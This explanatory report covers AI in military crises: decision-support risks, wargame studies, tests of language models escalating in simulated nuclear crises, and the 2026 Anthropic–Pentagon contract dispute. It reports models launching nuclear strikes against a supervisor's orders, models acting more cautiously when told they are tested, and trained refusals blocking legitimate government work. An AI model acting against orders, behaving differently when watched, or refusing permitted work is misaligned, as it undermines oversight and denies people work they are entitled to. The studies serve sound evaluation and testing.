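A missile-defence gun has little need to interpret signals, since a missile heading for the ship leaves little doubt about the other side's intent. Staff who use decision-support software can still recognise a gesture of restraint, provided the software reports it. The political scientist James Johnson argues that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. This is a fair concern about a tool that recommends how to respond to radio messages, but it seems too strong for one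 that translates them.

### Doubt about what the other side intended

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese general in a wargame run by Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. In the game, a Chinese AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people, and the two countries came close to war. The game illustrates the problem of convincing an angry rival that nobody meant to attack. It is not evidence that such failures are likely, because the malfunction was scripted.

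If a simple automatic gun fires by mistake, engineers may be able to find the fault and demonstrate it. A navy whose boat runs an opaque model may not know why the boat fired, and a government that attacked on purpose could also blame the software. With decision-support software, by contrast, the rival knows that a person gave the order and may assume that the attack was deliberate, even if that person acted on a false report.

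In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea, which made it easier to tell accidents from provocations. The rules do not fully cover uncrewed craft. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, a Russian fighter that dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it would have broken the agreement only if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution favoured new safety rules for uncrewed craft. They thought the United States and its allies would benefit from following the rules even if China did not.

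CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes decisions. In early 2023, CSIS had 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security play the leaders of Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one group how advanced Purple's military AI was. Over three rounds, Purple escalated from a dispute to widespread conventional strikes, following a script the players did not know about.

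CSIS reports six statistical comparisons between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not. Five showed no significant difference. For example, both groups saw similar risks of nuclear escalation. But in the last round, the players who did not know about the AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. Six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a government could make a crisis safer by revealing some of what its systems do.

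### Fewer lives at risk

Altmann and Sauer argue that leaders, especially in democracies, risk less politically when they send machines instead of soldiers, and may therefore use force more readily. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the US research organisation CNA, reaches a similar conclusion after a review of past operations. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same possibility for wars fought mostly by autonomous systems.

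To study how states respond to losing a drone, Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. He told four teams that the aircraft was a drone and three that it had carried a crew of four, all killed. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and one officer said of the lost drone, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three of the other teams recommended strikes.

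There were only seven teams, but all three that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever the aircraft, the chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

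Real incidents fit this pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But Russia may also have reacted more strongly because the jet was the second incident.

These findings concern remotely piloted drones, and the players were responding to the loss of their own aircraft. If an autonomous boat sinks another state's frigate by mistake and kills its sailors, the boat's lack of a crew will probably not make that state's government any calmer.

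Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make states use force more often but help limit escalation once a crisis begins. The overall effect depends on the size of each change. If drones make incidents three times as common but each is a quarter as likely to escalate, the number of escalations falls by 25 per cent, but if incidents become five times as common, it rises by 25 per cent.

Older missile defences also protect lives, but governments still have to send crews to operate most of them. Decision-support software doesn't change the danger crews face unless it directs uncrewed weapons, so it does little by itself to make force politically easier to use.

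### How often a false alarm could lead to an exchange

Suppose one navy's armed drone boats meet a rival's vessels in a strait 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year, and their software mistakes a harmless approach for an attack once in 10,000 encounters. If the boats can fire without human approval, they will fire by mistake about 1.8 times a year.

If operators check each alarm and stop 90 per cent of the mistaken shots, about one is fired every five and a half years. If the rival returns fire after one in five of these, an exchange of fire happens about once in 27 years on average, which means the chance of at least one in any ten years is about 31 per cent.

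| | Calm period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters a day | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mistaken shots that operators stop | 90% | 50% |
| Remaining shots that the rival answers | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Average time between exchanges | 27 years | about 4 months |

Human checks weaken in a crisis because operators have more alarms to review and less time for each. They also expect an attack, so they are more likely to believe a false alarm. Their commander may switch the boats to automatic fire for fear of losing them while an operator hesitates.

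The rival is also less forgiving in a crisis, for similar reasons. In a calm month its leaders may accept that a single shot was an accident, but after a week of threats the same shot looks like the start of an attack. By then they may also have given their captains permission to fire back, or switched on machines that do so automatically. An assessor should not use rates measured in calm conditions to calculate the risk in a crisis, because the same tension weakens both safeguards.

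With the table's crisis figures, the chance of an exchange within 30 days is about 21 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in an ordinary month. This assumes that the software's error rate stays the same in a crisis, although jamming, decoys and crowded waters would probably raise it. A real assessment would also need the error rate for human crews. If crews fired wrongly more often than the boats under the same conditions, replacing them could make the strait safer.

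### Striking first and fielding early

Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to encourage surprise attacks because they are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. A state that expects such an attack may strike before it loses its forces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could quickly destroy command centres and nuclear weapons. If a state doubts it could retaliate after an attack, it has a reason to use its nuclear weapons early. Pledges of human control over nuclear use do not remove this pressure, because the weapons that create it may be conventional.

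Horowitz doubts that a disarming attack would be so easy. An attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once, and the launchers could move while its missiles were in flight. Finding submarines would take large numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors. Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with AI than states that trust it.

Older defences and advisory software can cause some of the same fear. Altmann and Sauer recall that missile defence destabilised the Cold War. A state might be more tempted to strike first if its defences could stop most of the weakened retaliation. Software that only analyses satellite pictures can be just as alarming if it finds a rival's hidden launchers.

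Fear of a rival can also lead a state to field its weapons too early. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that this could affect American decisions. A RAND paper on nuclear war, quoted by Gizmodo, predicted pressure to use AI "before it is technologically mature".

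The arms-race argument, which should be taken seriously, is that restraint in automating weapons could itself cause a war. If a rival's boats fire in half a second while a navy's own boats wait ten seconds for an operator, the navy could lose its fleet in the first minute. A rival that knows this may be more willing to attack.

The reply is that an unreliable weapon is a poor deterrent. A boat that attacks friendly ships or mistakes cheap decoys for targets does not close the gap. A rival that overestimates the boat may also strike out of fear. Altmann and Sauer also doubt that any state would keep its lead for long, because others can copy or steal the software.

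Speed matters less in some conflicts than the argument implies. Harvard's Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan. A blockade can last for weeks, so firing a few seconds sooner would seldom decide the outcome. The centre also thinks US leaders are unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade, because of the risk of escalation and the opacity of advanced models.

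The arms-race argument therefore supports research, realistic testing and fast missile defences more strongly than sending untested weapons to patrol a disputed strait. The argument is stronger in a war that has already begun, such as Ukraine's, because an army loses soldiers while it waits to use the weapons and the conflict has less room to escalate.

### The case that automation calms a crisis

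CSIS argues that writers who expect AI to cause accidental wars often overlook the value of better information. If software shows that the ships gathering off a coast are fishing boats, a government has less reason to send its fleet. The players in CSIS's experiment recognised that a rival's warning software might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS thinks such software is more likely to miss real preparations, because wars are rare in the data used to train it. But which error is more likely depends on how sensitive developers make the alarm, and they may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real attack.

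Machines also do not panic. A drone boat has no crew to protect, so it can wait before firing, as a robot at a checkpoint can, but only if its navy programs it to wait.

Horowitz adds that leaders like to keep control over escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work, so both may be more cautious than critics expect. He says that researchers still lack the evidence to show whether AI makes nuclear crises more or less stable. He expects users to trust a new technology too much at first and perhaps too little later, once it has improved. If so, the danger is greatest just after an armed force adopts a system. This supports the case against early use, but it does not show that automation will always be destabilising.

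### What to ask about a planned deployment

An assessor should put these questions to the armed force that wants to deploy the system:

- How long does the system take from detection to firing, and what can a person realistically check in that time?
- If something fires on it, how many shots does it return, and at what?
- Has anyone tested it against warning shots, retreating ships and other signals of restraint?
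- Who may switch it to a more autonomous setting in a crisis, and what is its error rate in that setting?
- If it fires by mistake, how would the government stop it, and what could it show the rival within an hour to prove that the shot was an accident?
- Could it reach the rival's leaders, warning radars or nuclear forces, or look as if it could?
- Would the government send a crewed ship on the same mission?
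- What would the force lose by testing for another six months, and how does it know that the rival's system works?

An assessor can answer most of these questions from test records and orders, but needs a wargame to predict how the rival will respond. Lin-Greenberg's design would suit this well. The assessor could give several teams the same crisis, tell half of them that a human crew fired on their ship by mistake and the other half that an autonomous boat did, and compare their responses. This would test whether people forgive a machine's mistake more readily than a human crew's, which neither Lin-Greenberg nor CSIS did. Lin-Greenberg varied who was aboard the lost aircraft, and CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI.

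## Testing how language models behave in simulated crises

Staff who ask a language model for options in a crisis need to know what it tends to recommend when two states are close to fighting. Real crises are too rare to test this, so researchers run simulations in which models control imaginary governments or advise real ones, and count the actions the models choose.

### How a simulated crisis works

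Many later studies build on or respond to the simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). One language model plays all eight imaginary countries, which have different histories, aims and forces. On each of 14 simulated days, every country can send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then summarises the consequences, and every country receives the summary before its next turn. Drinkall's targeting simulations used a similar design.

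The researchers then score every action, giving −2 points for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack, so it takes 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear attack. Because language models' output is partly random, a single run could be a fluke. Rivera and colleagues therefore ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began quietly, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

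None of the five models significantly de-escalated in any setting, and some escalation scores rose by more than half in one turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent. Suppliers have long since replaced these models, but newer ones have behaved similarly. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and saw nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent them.

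A buyer who picks the model with the lower average escalation score may get the more violent one. In the quiet setting, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 points without taking any violent action. Llama 2 averaged only 4.44, although it sometimes attacked other countries and occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, and the points for its minor actions added up.

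Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results cannot show whether people would have escalated less. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a stand-off with Chinese boats near Taiwan, in which a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams playing the same game.

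GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling a model that every member was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to its choices. The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order of importance. Adding these orders made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

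### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced a planned action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear war against cities. The software ranked the options on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions, not the rankings.

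The side that chose the higher-ranked action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves, including alerts, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. But the scale ranks threats against cities above a limited strike, so the count may include some games in which a side threatened cities without any earlier strike. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

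| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of its two all-out wars and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been told that the other was about to strike first. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

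GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under deadlines. It lost all four of its games against other models when play could continue to the 40-turn limit, but won six of eight when the deadline was set at 12 to 20 turns. If those six wins had been distributed at random among the 12 games, the chance of all six being deadline games would be 28 in 924, or about 3 per cent. Its median peak escalation also rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and giving a final warning. But Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, defeat meant the destruction of the player's government, which could explain desperate moves even without a deadline.

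The rules may explain much of the aggression. A side that made concessions usually lost territory to its rival, so refusing to concede was often good play. The briefings also included calls to act. According to one, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and according to another, "all options must be considered", so a model that followed its briefing would look reckless.

Models still behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a game that lasted 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne's games are therefore stronger evidence that the choice of model affects escalation than that 95 per cent of real crises would turn nuclear.

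Payne's study had no human players either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students at US universities who had taken part in exercises on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

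The students, like the models, chose more severe actions in the second round, although Gemini and Claude escalated the most. Some of the escalation in such tests may therefore come from how people write crisis exercises, since the crises in them tend to worsen over time. Nobody measured how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, which weakens the comparison.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

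In a long simulated game, it is hard to tell which detail caused a model's choice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models single questions and changed one detail at a time in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. (This is Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, not the legal scholar of the same surname.) CSIS produced the benchmark with Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge planning project. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use, so the benchmark concerns the advice those humans might receive from models.

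Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis. The rest cover cooperating on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, with 25 scenarios each. Varying which real country makes the decision and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

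The escalation questions had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

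The models often gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
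| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Some disagreement between answers is reasonable when two options are about equally good, and a human staff might also split. But a commander who asks only once cannot know that a second answer might have been the opposite. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that five earlier models also gave answers with different meanings when they could write freely, so the multiple-choice format did not create the problem.

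The share of nuclear options varied widely with the country the model advised. Averaged across models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Even so, if an American headquarters used a model to predict North Korea's next move, and the model exaggerated that country's readiness to threaten nuclear war, planners might prepare for a threat that North Korea would not make.

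Jensen and colleagues also added sentences like those an anxious officer might easily type, saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude gave some of the least forceful answers to the escalation questions, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A test of crisis behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when it helps to negotiate a treaty.

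### The same model in different tests

GPT-5.2 seemed reckless in one study and restrained in another. It seemed reckless in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which tested nine models on the last move of a board game. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. Launching them would win the game at once, the enemy could not retaliate, and the instructions never mentioned civilians.

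| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A game that a nuclear launch always wins | A launch in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Payne | A nuclear-armed rival, and rules that reward the higher move | Tactical strikes and threats, but never deliberately all-out nuclear war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions about real states, with five options | Nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

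Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons. Launching is the winning move in that game, so choosing it is not the same as recommending nuclear war to a president. A buyer would also want to know about the refusals.

Even within that game, small changes in wording affected how often the model launched. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. When the English prompt instead told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

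Models may give dramatic answers in invented crises because they have nothing real to lose, or because the crises resemble text they were trained on. Rivera and colleagues suggest that their models learned from writing on international relations, which analyses how states escalate more often than how they de-escalate. Escalation does not require a model to recognise that a crisis is fictional, however, since Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and the models still escalated.

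A test can also make a model look safer than it is. Some models became less willing to start a war when Chupilkin told them they were being tested, mainly because they gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support at home. The relative weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase.

### Simple changes that reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued, in response to the early studies, that users can reduce escalation without technical skill, so calls to restrict the models are premature. They repeated the quiet scenario from Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and ran each variation ten times. Some variations lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, and others added a few dozen words to its instructions.

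| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asking the model to balance its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

These are large reductions for very little effort, and a supplier could build the last instruction into its product. That instruction reduced escalation but did not stop it. The average score on the final day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. Nuclear attacks fell from about six across the ten ordinary runs to none, but if they all came from one or two runs, the fall could be due to chance.

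Elbaum and Panter expected Mistral to escalate more than the models in Rivera's study, which would have made it a hard test for their fixes. If both papers calculated scores the same way, Mistral was a fairly easy test, because GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the quiet setting and GPT-3.5 averaged 20.87. Results from one small model can't establish whether the same sentence would restrain a larger one, and the orders that made GPT-3.5 more aggressive are a reason to check.

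Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more predictable but not necessarily better. If a model's most likely recommendation is a missile strike, a low temperature will produce that recommendation nearly every time. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

A lower escalation score is not always better. A government that ignores every provocation may encourage the next one. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the simulation does not measure whether countries achieve their aims. Telling a model to think about de-escalation might also lead it to omit a firm response that a commander ought to consider. Testers could check this by including crises in which most experts favour a firm response and seeing whether the model still offers one.

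### What a buyer should require

The buyer should test the system that staff will actually use, with its built-in instructions, documents and tools, because any of these can change its answers. The test questions should include tight deadlines, alarming language and every language that staff work in. The buyer should keep some of the questions secret. Jensen and colleagues have published all their scenarios, which helps other researchers but would also let a supplier train a model to do well on them.

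Each question should be run many times. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, the chance that it never does so in five runs is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵), and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Besides the average, the supplier should report how often the answers differed between runs and how often the model refused.

If the questions are multiple choice, testers should change the order of the options from run to run. In the benchmark's arms-control questions, Llama picked whichever of the two options came second 65 per cent of the time. Since the order was random, a model unaffected by it would have picked the second option about half the time. Testers should also run the same scenario with different countries. If the answers differ, someone who knows those countries' policies has to judge whether the difference makes sense.

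Tests should also let the model reject the options it is given. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original options of cooperating or refusing did not allow.

Free-form answers are more realistic but harder to score, and using another AI model to judge them adds a source of error. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees rule twice on the same 378 actions from a policy exercise, with the same dice rolls. The referees changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes when they could judge freely, but only 3 to 6 per cent when they started from a rulebook they could adjust. A buyer should ask for written scoring rules, repeated scoring, and human checks on a sample.

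Even a reliable score is hard to interpret without human answers to the same questions. The benchmark has none, so nobody can say whether recommending nuclear options 8 or 23 per cent of the time is more aggressive than a typical military staff would be. Because experts also disagree with one another, the buyer needs to put the questions to several teams of officers and measure how much their answers differ.

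Some of those teams should work with the model, because staff can refuse its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with an AI adviser or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Holbrook's participants, however, often deferred to a robot that answered at random. If officers reject nine out of ten reckless suggestions from one model but accept every one from another, the first model would do half as much damage even if it made reckless suggestions five times as often.

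Testers need to repeat the whole test for each new version of a model and for any different model from the same supplier. When neither side was ahead in the English version of Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs. An armed force that tested Opus and then switched to Sonnet to save money would have learned almost nothing about Sonnet.

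## Setting the terms on which a company supplies its model

Even when a model passes a buyer's tests, its supplier's terms may forbid uses that the law allows. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two such limits, and the lawsuits that followed made public much of their correspondence. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account and explains what a supplier can enforce once its model is on a classified network.

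### Four ways to limit a model

A supplier can write a limit into its contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, run software that monitors for misuse, or keep control of the servers so it can cut off access. Anthropic supplies national security agencies with Claude Gov, a separate version of its model with weaker controls than the commercial one.

| Method | What it can do | Weakness on a classified network |
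|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policies | Forbid a use and give the supplier grounds to end the contract | The supplier can't see how staff use the model, so it may never learn of a breach |
| Training | Make the model refuse a request that the supplier never sees | The request may not reveal what the answer is for |
| Monitoring software | Score requests for risk and, in commercial Claude, sometimes step in | On Claude Gov it can't step in, and Anthropic can't read the scores |
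| Control of the servers | Let the supplier change the model or cut off access | Anthropic hands the model over and can't alter it or shut it down afterwards |

Training a model to refuse works best when the request reveals its purpose, as a request for help making a biological weapon does. It works badly for a limit on autonomous weapons. Suppose the launcher drone's software sends a model a picture with the question "Does this show a rocket launcher?" An analyst writing a report might send an identical request. Nothing in the request shows whether a person will check the answer before a weapon fires, so the model would have to refuse both requests or answer both.

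Trained refusals can also block work that the supplier never meant to forbid. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. During a military operation there may be no time for such a fix. If a model wrongly refused one request in 200 and a mission needed 100 answers, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A buyer can measure the rate of wrong refusals before relying on the model, but only if the test requests resemble the real ones.

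On a classified network, a ban on autonomous weapons depends mostly on the buyer honoring the contract in good faith. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military work allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger when it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, or when it awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

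The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In the same section of his memorandum, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

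A contract that allows "any lawful use" still excludes illegal uses, but it lets the Pentagon decide what is legal. It also permits uses that are lawful but premature. No US law bans autonomous weapons as a class, so if senior officials approved one under Directive 3000.09, the supplier could not object to its model being used in that weapon.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits.

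Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### Reliability against a private veto

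Amodei gave the Pentagon the same reason for the weapons limit in private as in his public statement, which was that Claude was not yet reliable enough. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. A manufacturer ought to tell a customer about such limitations, which the customer may not be able to discover alone.

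Besides citing reliability, Anthropic argued that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". This matters to a buyer because test results could remove an objection about reliability but not one about values. Without a stated test, the Pentagon also could not tell how long the limit would last.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not be able to block lawful operations. The most concrete evidence for this concern came from Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. No commander under missile attack could do that. The California court treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

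Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case, makes a more careful version of the objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

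The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war, as Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March. The government later abandoned most of this argument because Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model after delivery. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company could secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivery. Lawfare also reports the government's concern about undisclosed guardrails.

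The fear of tampering is reasonable up to a point. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before staff use it, but ordinary tests can miss deliberate tampering. However, any supplier could tamper with its model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque models, so the remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic.

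Michael based his view that Anthropic might make its software stop working partly on a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

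The Pentagon's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge under section 3252, a 2011 military procurement law. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, because Congress assigned challenges under that law to that court alone.

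| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of act, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Can a supplier's openly stated limits count? | No, because the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | Yes, even if the supplier means well |
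| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law in response to espionage, after a foreign intelligence service got into Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive. Judge Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She also ruled against Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported that ban.

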